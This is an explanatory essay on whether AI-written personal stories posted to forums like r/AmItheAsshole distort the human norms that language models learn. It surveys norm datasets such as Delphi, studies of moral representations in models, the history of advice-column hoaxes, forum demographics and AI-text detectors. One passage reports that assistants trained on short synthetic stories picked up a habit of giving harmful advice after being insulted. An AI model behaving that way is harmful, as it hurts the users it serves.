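# AI-written personal stories and the human norms that models learn from the web

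## How models learn norms from everyday stories

A language model is a program that learns to predict text, and much of the text it learns from is ordinary people writing about their own lives. They ask strangers for advice, confess, complain about relatives and landlords, and review restaurants. In doing so, they reveal what they consider decent or shabby, and other people agree or object in reply. This public writing is a record of human norms, from which a model can infer what people do, approve of and blame.

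AI now writes some of the personal stories that people post online. Some people ask a chatbot to tidy up a true story before they post it, and others ask it to make one up. A synthetic anecdote is a first-person story of everyday life that an AI wrote entirely or mostly and that somebody presents as real. Developers collect training text for new models from the same websites where these stories appear, so a new model may learn how people behave partly from events that never happened. How much that matters depends on what a model learns from a story.

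### One thread in three parts

The usual example is r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a Reddit forum. *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* (Reagle, 2025) recounts that Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 after a quarrel over an office thermostat. By 2022, Reddit was reporting it as the site's most-viewed community. A poster describes a conflict, readers reply with a verdict, and after 18 hours a bot tallies the replies and labels the post. The verdicts are YTA ("you're the asshole") if the poster is to blame, NTA ("not the asshole") if the other party is, ESH ("everyone sucks here") if both are, NAH ("no assholes here") if neither is, and INFO if readers need more detail.

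The following thread is invented.

> AITA for sending my neighbour the kennel bill? I agreed to mind her dog for free from Friday to Sunday. On Sunday night she texted that she was staying at the lake until Wednesday. I work twelve-hour shifts, so on Monday I took the dog to a kennel and sent her the $140 bill. She says a friend would have found a way to keep the dog.

Twenty people reply. Fourteen vote NTA, five vote YTA and one votes ESH. Most of the fourteen write that the neighbour changed the agreement without asking. Most of the five who blame the poster think she should have phoned before spending someone else's money.

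The thread has a scenario (the situation told), a verdict (the readers' judgement, here 14 to 5 to 1) and reasons (the grounds they give). A model in training goes through it one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model to lower −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that really came next. Over many threads the total is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. The probability of a whole thread splits into three factors:

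p(thread) = p(scenario) × p(verdict | scenario) × p(reasons | scenario, verdict)

To do well on the scenario factor, a model has to learn which situations are common, such as people doing unpaid favours for neighbours, favours lasting longer than planned, and kennels sending bills. The verdict factor depends on whom readers blame. If seven in ten replies to stories like this one open with NTA, the best forecast for the next reply is a 0.7 chance of NTA, so the model gains from learning how much readers disagree as well as what most of them think. The reasons factor depends on which reasons people treat as relevant. In the kennel thread, these include the broken agreement and the failure to phone. Nobody mentions which of the two women earns more, and over enough threads a model can also learn from that omission.

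Models that learn from everyday stories learn what people post about, which differs from what they do. According to Reagle, AITA's moderators forbid stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence, so the forum left out many kinds of human conflict well before chatbots.

Developers build an assistant in two stages. Pretraining, the first and larger stage, applies the prediction exercise just described to a vast body of text. It produces a base model, which continues whatever text someone gives it. Post-training then uses chosen examples and preferences to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions politely. Everyday stories enter mostly during pretraining, mixed with other text and without labels showing which are true. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assumed that models train extensively on Reddit, including AITA, and took care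 to disguise the posts they used for test questions. Reddit also sells this material through data licensing deals, which Reagle puts at $203 million over two to three years.

### From threads to datasets

Around 2020, researchers mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington in Seattle began turning such stories into explicit data about norms.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) uses the forum's own material most directly. Its dataset contains 32,766 AITA stories from November 2018 to April 2019 and 626,714 verdicts from the replies, and its models predict how the votes split rather than only which verdict won. In the sample for which the paper gives frequencies, 54.4% of individual verdicts blame the other party and 29.8% blame the person who wrote the story. A model trained on AITA therefore learns, among other things, that when one side describes a quarrel,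 the other side is usually blamed.

They wanted real anecdotes because, they argued, fiction and non-fiction probably misrepresent the situations people run into, and data from paid crowdworkers often has telltale patterns that make models brittle. But the dataset relies on the posters' word that their anecdotes are real. It marks a story as "historical" if its title carries the tag AITA and as "hypothetical" if the tag is WIBTA ("would I be the asshole"). The filters caught things like deleted posts, moderators' notices and very short texts, but rules like these can't establish whether the events in a story happened.

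For *Social Chemistry 101*, Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020) gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations: 32,000 post titles from the Reddit forum r/confessions, 30,000 from AITA, 30,000 sentences from ROCStories (a corpus of short everyday stories) and 12,000 titles from the newspaper advice column Dear Abby. Paid workers then wrote 292,000 "rules of thumb" for these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Workers also sorted the rules along 12 dimensions, including how many people would agree, how much cultural pressure there is and whether the act is legal. The workers' judgements replace the forum readers' own verdicts and reasons.

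*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) worked in the opposite direction, from norms to stories. Workers were given a norm from Social Chemistry 101 and asked to write a seven-sentence story around it, with a moral action, an immoral action and a consequence for each. The 12,000 stories that passed checking are openly fictional and tidier than real life. A classifier given only an action could tell whether it was the moral one about 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to 98 or 99% when the classifier was also given the consequence, because the workers tended to give good actions good outcomes. Emelin and colleagues remark that this pattern may be mostly true to reality. AITA gives some reason to doubt that, since many of its posters acted defensibly, according to its readers, and still ended up in an argument because of what they did.

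Delphi is the best-known product of this line of work. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements that they called a moral textbook for machines. Delphi returned "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" again for killing one to please a child. The later journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), lists the sources as about 1.5 million judgements from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from Moral Stories, 28,000 from a dataset on social bias and 21,000 from ETHICS, a set of clear-cut moral cases. Well over 90% of the judgements therefore trace back, directly or through Moral Stories, to the same 104,000 one-line situations.

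The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and not all of its answers were sound. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 million on one's children's Christmas presents as acceptable, but not $15 billion. Visitors also got racist and sexist verdicts from it, and the site added a disclaimer within days.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) made the more serious criticism in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argued that a model of this kind can at best reproduce the judgements of the particular people who supplied the data, at the time they supplied it, and that an average of opinions is no substitute for ethics, which people work out by arguing. They also complained that AITA wholly or substantially underlies Scruples, Social Chemistry 101 and Moral Stories. This is a bit strong for Social Chemistry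 101, since AITA supplied under a third of its situations, but AITA and r/confessions, which are both on Reddit, together supplied about 60%. That is a narrow base for a dataset of human norms, and it would give fake posts on one site an unusually large influence.

Delphi, which was trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments, matched their labels on 92.8% of unseen examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2020, matched 60.2%, and the later GPT-4 matched 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues took the gap as a sign that web text and general alignment training leave models short of moral knowledge. However, GPT-3's score rose to 82.8% when the prompt included some worked examples, and Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the data. A few examples can show a model what form of answer the researchers want, but they can hardly teach it the manners and morals of a whole society,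 so the models probably had most of that knowledge already.

Later researchers have mainly used this material to test models. Russo and colleagues built a successor dataset from AITA posts of late 2024, pairing 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgements and people's written reasons. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) draws on both the Norm Bank and AITA. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) prompts models for one of the five AITA verdicts and then, separately, for a paragraph of explanation.

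Other projects have tried to cover norms beyond North America, and language models have begun to write the stories. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that infers which cultural norms apply to a situation. They started from 610 statements of norms across 124 countries and regions, and had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 write scenarios in which somebody follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act. Over six years, the source of everyday stories for research on norms has shifted from forum posters to paid workers to a language model.

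### What base models already contain

If most of the knowledge was there already, it should be present in a model that has had no moral training. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) tested this on BERT, an early language model from Google, in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They took the model's internal vectors for questions such as "Should I lie?" and computed the axis along which those vectors varied most. That axis accounted for only about a quarter of the variation, but actions lined up along it from things one shouldn't do to things one should, and their positions correlated with the ratings people gave in two user studies. BERT had learned mainly from English books and Wikipedia, so a model does not need forum threads to learn a rough ordering of right and wrong.

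In a finer-grained 2026 study, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, which divides moral concern into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find a direction for each foundation, they averaged a model's internal activity over short scenarios about it and subtracted the average over contrasting scenarios. The scenarios were standard vignettes, plus extra ones that GPT-5 mini wrote and people checked. They then fed the models real Reddit posts labelled by human annotators and measured whether, for example, posts labelled as being about care lay further along the care direction than posts without that label.

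In all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, moral content was separable from breaches of social convention, though the separation ranged from slightly better than chance to substantial. This structure existed before post-training, and different developers' recipes changed it in different ways. The care direction became sharper in one of Meta's Llama models, while all five directions became fainter in one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The directions also affect output. When Yu and colleagues artificially pushed a model's activity along a direction, its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted accordingly in 68 of 70 cases.

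Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, examined whether models use the distinction between morals and manners. They tested 14 base and post-trained models on 227 pairs of short phrases. In one moral pair, for example, the better phrase describes comforting a crying child and the worse one describes mocking the child. Other pairs differ in etiquette (greeting or avoiding the host at a party), prudence, taste or the handling of evidence. The researchers copied the output of one attention head at a time, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones, from the run on the better phrase into the run on the worse phrase. They then measured how far the model's answer moved.

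In each model, the ten heads that seemed to drive moral answers contributed about the same share to answers about other norms. The ratio of their share on moral pairs to their share on the rest was 1.00 (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompt contained the word "morally", and 0.90 without it. Switching these heads off removed 37 to 39% of the difference the models drew between acceptable and unacceptable conduct on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, compared with 1 to 3% for ten random heads. Yet when a prompt asked what kind of matter was at stake, the models picked the right standard 81 to 92% of the time. Removing the information about the standard weakened moral verdicts by only 2 to 11% in seven of the eight models tested.

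The two findings are broadly compatible. Yu and colleagues detected the distinction between morals and manners in a model's activity, but the model makes little use of that distinction when it produces a verdict. Talat and colleagues had objected that the Norm Bank classes health advice as morality, with Delphi returning "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Ordinary models also seem to conflate these kinds of judgement.

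The coarse structure of the norms that models learn looks robust to synthetic anecdotes. It appears in BERT, which was trained without Reddit, and in seven base models from several developers, and it is hard to see how any number of invented disputes would erase the difference between comforting a child and mocking one. Synthetic anecdotes could more easily distort the finer details that everyday stories supply: how often a situation comes up, how people split on a close case, and how wide a range of grounds they accept. None of these studies measured how much of this detail comes from anecdotes and how much from novels or sermons. Finding out would require changing the training text itself.

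### Four cases that people confuse

Complaints about "fake stories" online lump together four things that do different damage to the record.

| Case | Scenario | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| True story polished by AI | Real events, altered wording and emphasis | Human, but on the altered telling | Readers' own; the poster's may shift |
| False story by a person | Invented | Human | Human |
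| False story by AI | Invented, on a model's idea of what is typical | Human if people reply, otherwise the AI's | Human if people reply, otherwise the AI's |
| AI reply to a real story | Intact | Altered | Altered |

A true story polished by AI is AI-edited text, which means that a person drafted it and an AI substantially revised it. The events may be real, but the wording is no longer the person's own. Polishing doesn't change the number of real situations described. Russo and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme version of such text by having GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, retell AITA posts without the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% of retellings that the same model never recognised as AITA material in three attempts, and attached the original readers' verdicts to them. On a live forum, readers vote on the polished version instead. If the chatbot has made the poster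 sound calmer and more reasonable than the draft did, some votes may well change.

People posted false stories on AITA long before chatbots, and one moderator told Reagle that users of r/AmITheAngel, a forum that discusses AITA posts, tend to call out fakes. When a person invents a story, only the scenario is false, probably in ways that make it more dramatic. Readers who believe it still give honest verdicts and reasons, much as they would about a hypothetical case.

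When an AI writes a false personal story, it bases the scenario on what it has learned about what usually happens. In NormCraft, which does this openly and with no intent to deceive, the norm came first and the model wrote a situation to fit it. A story made this way is not evidence of how often the situation arises or whether the norm holds up against facts that complicate it. On AITA, human readers may still supply the judgement. A blog post or review usually has no readers in that role, so the story's own moral has to serve as verdict and reasons, and the AI has supplied both along with the scenario.

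An AI reply to a real story adds a model's judgement to the human ones, and it is easy to overlook because the story itself is real. Russo and colleagues compared the reasons that models and people gave for their judgements of the same dilemmas. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, against 35.2% for people's top ten. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. On the dilemmas that divided people most, even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually that the conduct was acceptable. The median story in Scruples has only eight verdicts, so a few AI replies could shift the overall result, and two of the eight would be a quarter of the vote.

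The cases also differ in how easy they are to spot. A detector, a program that estimates from the wording whether an AI wrote a text, tends to flag a true story polished by AI and pass a hoax written by a human, because it can't check whether the events happened. Any count of AI-written posts that relies on a detector therefore mixes true stories that an AI reworded with stories that an AI made up.

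## Three views of what invented stories do to the record

Even if a detector could tell reworded true stories from invented ones and count every invented story on AITA, people would still disagree about whether the count mattered. Some researchers expect AI-written text to distort what later models learn about how people live and judge. There are also decent reasons to expect little effect. A third view, suggested by the history of advice columns, is that the forums were never a faithful record of human norms, so synthetic anecdotes can do less damage than people assume. These arguments mostly come from work on web text in general, or on advice forums without considering language models, and they need some adapting before they apply to personal stories.

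### Distortion

The distortion view holds that AI-written stories, which differ from the stories people tell, get into training text, and that the next model picks up those differences and then helps to write the next batch of stories.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating all four steps. The researchers estimated how much of the web that automated programs can collect contains AI-generated or AI-edited text. They concluded that, because developers train on that web, earlier models "increasingly shape the conventions, style, and norms of newer ones". Their evidence covers only the first step, because they counted pages but did not compare the norms in them or train a model on them. Smaller studies bear on the middle steps. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes GPT-4o-mini's stories as homogeneous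 and culturally stereotyped. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants given extra training on short synthetic stories picked up traits of the characters, including a habit of giving harmful advice after an insult.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) gives a reason to worry about norms in particular. Models learn people's beliefs from text, generate content that reinforces those beliefs, and then learn from that content. The paper predicts that beliefs will become less varied and that a population may eventually settle on false ones. It cites simulations with AI agents and sudden, lasting drops in diversity after OpenAI released new versions of GPT. The drops fit the hypothesis, but a new release can change other things at the same time, such as who uses the product and for what. This loop also runs through people who chat with a model, so it would operate even if nobody posted AI-written stories.

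Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, take that thought further. A person who would once have asked a friend about a failing relationship now asks a chatbot, and may act on the answer without checking it. Suppose she then posts a true account of what happened, in her own words. A good detector would classify it as human-written, but a model helped cause the events it describes. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno argue that the usual remedies, such as keeping old text, filtering out AI text and paying people to write new text, can keep AI text out of a training set but cannot make people's behaviour independent of AI again. They admit that nobody knows how common such delegation is. Most of the studies they cite measured people's willingness to consult AI, or their own reports of doing so, rather than the decisions they made.

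This worry is real, but it is mostly about people. If chatbots have changed how people end relationships, a record that reflects the change is accurate, and a model that learns from it learns how people now behave. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno would probably answer that the loss of variety does harm even if the record is accurate. When many people take advice from the same few systems, they make the same mistakes, and a society needs some people to do things differently in order to notice that a common practice is bad.

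*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) explains how a model's phrasing could become a norm without any retraining. It separates four stages: a model generates a formulation, somebody selects it, other people take it up, and it persists. For example, chatbots might often have their narrators announce that they are "protecting their peace". One such post changes nothing. But if readers start using the phrase in their own posts, and then scolding posters who put other people's comfort first, the forum has acquired a norm that a model helped to supply. People filter the phrasing at every stage after the first, so this account is less alarming than one in which models simply train on their own output. People filter less well when they don't know where a phrase came from, and a synthetic anecdote hides its origin. The paper is conceptual analysis, and it sets out what evidence would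 support or refute the account but doesn't provide any.

### How far a small share goes

How much the distortion view should trouble anyone depends on how many stories are synthetic and how different they are. Let *a* be the synthetic share of the stories in a training set. The rate of some piece of conduct in the pooled text is then

observed rate = (1 − *a*) × human rate + *a* × synthetic rate

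so the observed rate differs from the human rate by *a* × (synthetic rate − human rate). Two rates can differ by 100 percentage points at most. A synthetic share of 2% therefore can't move any overall average by more than 2 points, however odd the synthetic stories are.

The same 2% can have a much larger effect on one narrow kind of story. In an invented example, a training set holds a million stories about everyday quarrels, and AI wrote 20,000 of them. The narrator gives in at the end of 30% of the human stories and 60% of the AI ones. Quarrels about minding a neighbour's pet make up one in 2,000 of the human stories but one in 20 of the AI ones.

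| | Human | Synthetic | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stories | 980,000 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Narrator gives in | 30% | 60% | 30.6% |
| Pet-minding stories | 490 | 1,000 | 1,490 |
| Narrator gives in, pet-minding stories only | 30% | 60% | 50.1% |

Across all the stories, the share of narrators who give in rises from 30% to 30.6%, too small a change to notice. In the pet-minding stories it rises from 30% to 50%, because AI wrote two-thirds of them. Pet-minding quarrels also look about three times as common as they are in human writing, at 1,490 in a million instead of 500. In the terms of the kennel thread, a small number of synthetic anecdotes has changed how often the scenario seems to come up and how it seems to end.

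An effect this large requires synthetic stories to cluster heavily in certain kinds. For AI to have written half the stories of some kind, that kind has to be (1 − *a*)/*a* times as common among synthetic stories as among human ones, where *a* is AI's share of all stories. That is 49 times as common if the share is 2%, and nine times if it is 10%. One person who asks a chatbot for variations on a plot that did well last week could produce even the 49-fold difference.

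Kinds of story that AI never writes become only slightly rarer, since their frequency in the pool is multiplied by 1 − *a*, a drop of 2% in this example. A single round of mixing can greatly inflate the frequency of one kind of story, but it can't make another kind disappear. For that to happen, AI text would have to replace human text, or models would have to be trained on model output over many rounds, which is the process behind model collapse.

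The formula also treats a model as if it pooled every story. A real model's predictions depend on the preceding text, so it can learn that quarrels in smooth, balanced prose tend to end with the narrator giving in, and that quarrels full of typos and capital letters tend to end some other way. The human pattern would then survive, attached to human-sounding text. But assistants write in smooth, balanced prose themselves, so the synthetic pattern may shape their answer to a question about a neighbour's dog.

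### A small effect

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion, because the shift is small if the share is small or the two rates are close. The small-effect view rests on reasons to expect a small share and close rates, and on reasons to think that neither matters much.

People wrote about their lives online for decades before chatbots, and much of that writing still exists. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, had 456,200 AITA posts and almost 37 million direct replies to work with, all from 2022 or earlier. New synthetic stories dilute that writing but don't erase it. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved that repeated training on an accumulating mixture of human and AI data converges on the human distribution, provided that fresh human data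 keep arriving. But the proof assumes that the human distribution doesn't change, which Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno doubt. Old posts also can't show how people judge new situations, such as a best man having a chatbot write his wedding speech.

Models also learn norms from many sources besides personal stories. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that they absorb conventional values from billions of human texts and conversations, because writers typically present arguments and actions that their readers will find acceptable. The rough ordering of right and wrong in BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia, fits that argument well. A chatbot that has absorbed conventional values will mostly write stories that respect them, so the synthetic and human rates in the formula should nearly coincide on basic matters like theft or cruelty.

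The argument is weaker for more specific norms. No statute and few novels settle whether someone looking after a dog for free can charge its owner for a kennel, so there is much less other text to offset a batch of bad stories.

Another view considers what readers get from the stories, true or not. Gawker's *Enjoy Obviously Fake Advice-Column Letters for What They Are* considered a letter that many people took for a fake and concluded that "it doesn't matter". Laura Michet, in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit*, suspects that much of the audience knows the wilder sagas are fiction. She thinks readers play along because invented cases let them debate harder moral questions than real life usually offers, and judging the cases together creates a sense of shared values. Moral philosophers have long used made-up cases for the same purpose. Vice's *r/relationships*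 coverage describes people who left bad relationships after reading the comments on such posts, whether or not the posts were fake. On this view, most of the value is in the comments. Reagle's *Dear Reddit, Am I the Asshole?*, a book due in 2027, similarly argues that thousands of pseudonymous commenters have more experience and expertise than traditional columnists, and that this experience and expertise now train AI advisers.

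People judge AITA posts in the comments, which averaged 140 per post between November 2022 and April 2023, according to Reagle's *amitheasshole flairs*, a tabulation of data from the forum's bot. Even a chatbot-written post could therefore attract more than a hundred human comments.

This defence depends on the commenters being people. In the same data, the comment that ended up with the most votes appeared, on average, 14.5 minutes after the post, long before the bot tallied the verdicts, so being early evidently helps. A program can reply within seconds, so a small number of AI replies could take up a large share of the most prominent places in a thread, where other readers see them before making up their own minds.

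The last argument for the small-effect view is that if post-training decides how an assistant behaves, a few strange stories in pretraining may make no practical difference. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* describes post-training as a way of aligning models with legal and ethical requirements, and notes that GPT-4o-mini does well at refusing requests that involve harassment, extremism or self-harm. But developers have written policies on harassment and extremism, and are much less likely to have one on kennel bills. Where post-training gives no guidance, an assistant presumably falls back on what it learned in pretraining.

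### The wrong baseline

Both of these views concern how far synthetic anecdotes pull a model away from the human record, which they take as the standard. The wrong-baseline view is that the human record is itself a questionable standard. Its starting point is that people have made up letters to advice columns for as long as the columns have existed.

*Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?* (Reagle, 2025) traces these hoaxes back to 1693, when the playwright Elkanah Settle wrote under a false name to the *Athenian Mercury*, which ran the first advice column. His letter supported the editors with learned quotations. They printed it with thanks, and two months later he revealed the trick in the script of a comedy. In 1978 the American columnist Ann Landers fell for a hoax about houseplants. A 1991 survey found that most newspaper editors believed they often received bogus submissions, including letters.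 In 2004 someone sent Dear Abby the plot of a *Simpsons* episode.

The hoaxers moved to Reddit with other users. Reagle's most elaborate example is a 2022 series of posts by a woman who said she had quarrelled with her husband over a paternity test and then discovered that the hospital had switched their baby. Within 51 days, by her account, the family had taken new genetic tests, found a lawyer, hired an investigator, located their biological child, settled with the hospital and begun adoption proceedings. She also wrote that her husband had recognised the story on a particular YouTube channel, but Reagle found no such story there. Moderators removed her posts from three forums and tagged one as a suspected fake.

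The novelist Bennett Madison recounts in *Help! I Couldn't Stop Writing Fake Dear Prudence Letters That Got Published* that he sent about 25 invented letters to Slate's advice column from late 2018 onwards, and that at least 12 got an answer. He found that a good fake had to be both plausible and ridiculous. His last one, about a husband who kept his Covid mask on during sex, ended up on Fox News, where Tucker Carlson read from it above a caption about terrified liberals. Carlson used the letter as evidence of how a certain sort of person lives, and training a language model on it in effect does the same.

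The other is a woman who calls herself CartoonsHateHer, whose *Troll Handbook* (2020) recounts 77 hoaxes across 16 Reddit forums. She told MEL Magazine that she liked weddings because wedding drama is always slightly believable, and that she chose divisive topics so that people would argue in the comments. In one AITA post, she posed as a bride who had sorted her guests into Hogwarts houses and couldn't see why they minded. She also listed plots she thought were almost always fake, such as the husband with a bizarre obsession and the infertile couple with an outrageous request. Michet lists similar plots, in which a security camera happens to catch everything, a divorce goes through in weeks, or an enemy comes back to beg forgiveness. So even before chatbots, fakes may have outnumbered true accounts in some narrow kinds of story, and some of those fakes are probably in every large training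 set.

Nobody knows how many fakes there were, however, and the wrong-baseline view holds only if there were many. Seventy-seven confessed hoaxes and 25 letters are very few compared with the 456,200 AITA posts that Hou and colleagues collected. Hoaxers who were never caught must add to the total, but by an unknown amount.

Chatbot fakes may also differ from human ones. Madison took more than two years to write his 25 letters, and a chatbot can write as many in a few minutes. Human hoaxers also have their own obsessions. Madison kept returning to Disney and Brooklyn manners, while CartoonsHateHer liked to add a detail nobody else would have thought of, such as Lenin belonging in Slytherin. Because their inventions are skewed in different ways, the distortions partly cancel out. If thousands of people ask the same few chatbots for a story, the results are likely to be skewed in the same way.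 But human hoaxers aim to be outrageous, so a dull chatbot anecdote may be closer to ordinary life than a brilliant hoax.

### Who posts and who votes

The sincere posts come from an unusual group of people. Reddit as a whole leans male and young. *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) cites 2024 figures of 61% men and 44% aged 18 to 29. About 97% of Reddit's posts and comments are in English, according to Reagle. AITA, unlike the rest of Reddit, has a majority of women, but it is no more representative of humanity.

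The best information about the users of r/AmITheAsshole comes from an August 2019 survey of more than 15,000 people. Vice's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?' This Is Who Decides* describes the survey, which a journalist ran with the moderators' help.

- Over 68% lived in North America and 22% in Europe, and more than 80% were white.
- 77% were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4% were 45 or older.
- Just under 70% had never married.
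- About 75% placed themselves left of centre, and 83% leaned liberal on social issues.
- Over 35% were atheists and 30% agnostics, while fewer than 15% were Christians.

On a standard questionnaire about moral foundations, they gave the most weight to harm and fairness and the least to purity. A model that learned moral reasoning from AITA would be trained on many arguments about who hurt whom and who did more than their share, and far fewer about duty to parents or what is sacred. Most people in the world would find this selection strange.

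The survey's respondents were self-selected and made up at most 1.5% of the forum's subscribers. Vice reports that 63% were female but warns that women are more likely to complete surveys, and one moderator suspected that the angry teenage boys he often dealt with had skipped this one. Hou and colleagues found a similar figure by searching posts from 2014 to 2022 for tags such as "F29", which posters use to give their sex and age. Of the 105,376 users whose details were consistent, 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998. This method misses anyone who never posted their details, but its errors differ from those of a survey, so the female majority is probably real.

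Posters and judges are mostly different people. Of the 2.4 million accounts in Hou and colleagues' data, 70% had only commented, 21% had only posted, and 9% had done both. Just over half of the respondents to the Vice survey had never posted or commented. Only 2.7% said they mainly came to help the poster, while 39% came because the posts were entertaining, so the audience rewards good stories over representative ones.

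Having mostly female commenters may skew the verdicts, and Hou and colleagues' figures allow a rough check. They analysed 126,716 verdicts for which they knew the age and gender of both the poster and the commenter. A commenter of the poster's own gender was 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear the poster of blame, and the gap was 5.4 points when the other party to the quarrel was of a different gender from both of them. Women wrote 81% of these verdicts. If that fell to half, the same-gender effect alone would lower the share of verdicts in favour of female posters by about 1 point. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that readers were more likely to blame posters who described themselves as men, which could reflect bias, what the men did, or how they told it.

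A one-point difference is small, so the gender of the voters seems to be a minor flaw in AITA as a record of norms. Politics, religion and nationality may matter more, but people rarely put those in a tag. The stories may be the larger problem. Peter Ditto, a psychologist whom Vice consulted, pointed out that posters give readers the same information they had when they acted, so readers tend to see things the poster's way. According to Reagle's tabulation, voters cleared the poster in 72% of posts between November 2022 and April 2023, which is more often than most families would say the person telling the story was right.

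Hardly any of what people let pass or settle with a quick word gets written down, though it is a good part of everyday morality. Someone who minds a neighbour's dog for three extra days and forgets about it writes no post. *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* makes the broader point that models have minimal access to unscripted conversation, which is the vast majority of speech.

### If the baseline is wrong

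When the human record is already skewed, adding synthetic stories can make it more accurate or less accurate. In the invented figures used earlier, narrators gave in at the end of 30% of human stories and 60% of synthetic ones. If people give in 45% of the time in real quarrels, including those nobody posts about, the synthetic stories pull the record towards the truth. Even the pet-minding stories, where the pooled rate jumped to 50%, end up closer to real life than they were before. If the true figure is 20%, the same stories make the record less accurate. Hardly anyone has measured how the general population behaves in situations this specific, so there is usually no way to tell which case applies.

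More human data from the same source would not fix the problem. Wang and colleagues show that if the fresh human data always come from the same biased source, repeated training converges on the biased distribution. Their result about contamination is therefore reassuring only to people who already trust the source.

Some people take the more constructive view that if the stories developers find online are a poor guide, developers could use stories written for the purpose instead. Developers already rely on invention to some extent. According to *Generative AI & Fictionality* (2026), engineers commonly believe that the language of fiction is rich enough to cover all manner of social situations, although the paper calls that belief unexamined. Work such as *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) goes further and chooses training material to try to instil particular values. The paper warns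 that the same techniques can instil undesirable values, and asks developers to disclose such interventions and to involve many parties in deciding which values to encode.

Written examples may well be the better way to teach an assistant how to behave, but they are a worse way to teach it how people behave, because their writers decide in advance how each story ends. In Moral Stories, for example, good deeds mostly end happily. An assistant needs both kinds of knowledge. A novel or a set of teaching stories is also usually identifiable as such, whereas a synthetic anecdote looks like testimony, and nobody has chosen its moral carefully.

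### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to six questions of fact.

- How large a share of everyday stories online does AI write, both overall and within particular kinds of story?
- How many of those stories reach training data, and how much older human writing sits beside them?
- Do AI-written stories carry different norms from human ones, and if so, are those norms closer to or further from what people outside the forums do and approve of?
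- Does a model that trains on such stories still behave differently after post-training?
- Does any change grow from one generation of models to the next, or does a steady supply of human writing hold it in check?
- Can developers filter out synthetic anecdotes without also losing the true stories that people polished with AI?

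## How much of Reddit's advice and storytelling is AI-written

Reddit is the easiest place to study how much online advice and storytelling is AI-written. AITA and r/confessions supplied much of the research data on norms, and Reddit's archives let researchers compare posts from before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Counts so far suggest that the AI-written share is small but has grown quickly. In the large advice and confession forums that researchers have checked, a strict detector flagged at most about 4% of long posts in any quarter up to the end of 2024. In a small sample from r/ADHD, a forum for people with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, another detector flagged 21% of posts from 2025. There is no reliable figure for AITA.

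### How a detector scores a post

Some detectors measure how predictable the words of a text are. Fast-DetectGPT, which the two largest studies below both used, runs a post through a small language model and compares each word with what the model expected at that point. Suppose a post begins "I told her I was", and the model gives a probability of 0.5 to "sorry", 0.3 to "leaving" and 0.2 to "livid". The average log-probability to expect here is −1.03. If the next word is "sorry", its log-probability is −0.69, which is 0.34 above expectation. If it is "livid", the figure is −1.61, which is 0.58 below. The detector adds up these differences over the whole post and scales the total by the amount of variation that the model's own probabilities imply:

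score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected log-probabilities) / √(sum of variances)

Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so their posts tend to score high. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) found that Reddit posts from before ChatGPT averaged about −0.1 on this scale. When they gave GPT-4o the titles of real posts and asked it to write new posts in "plain casual prose", the results averaged 2.4. Scores in both groups typically varied by about 1 point around the average, so the groups overlap. The method needs no training examples, but repetitive or formulaic text written by people can also score high.

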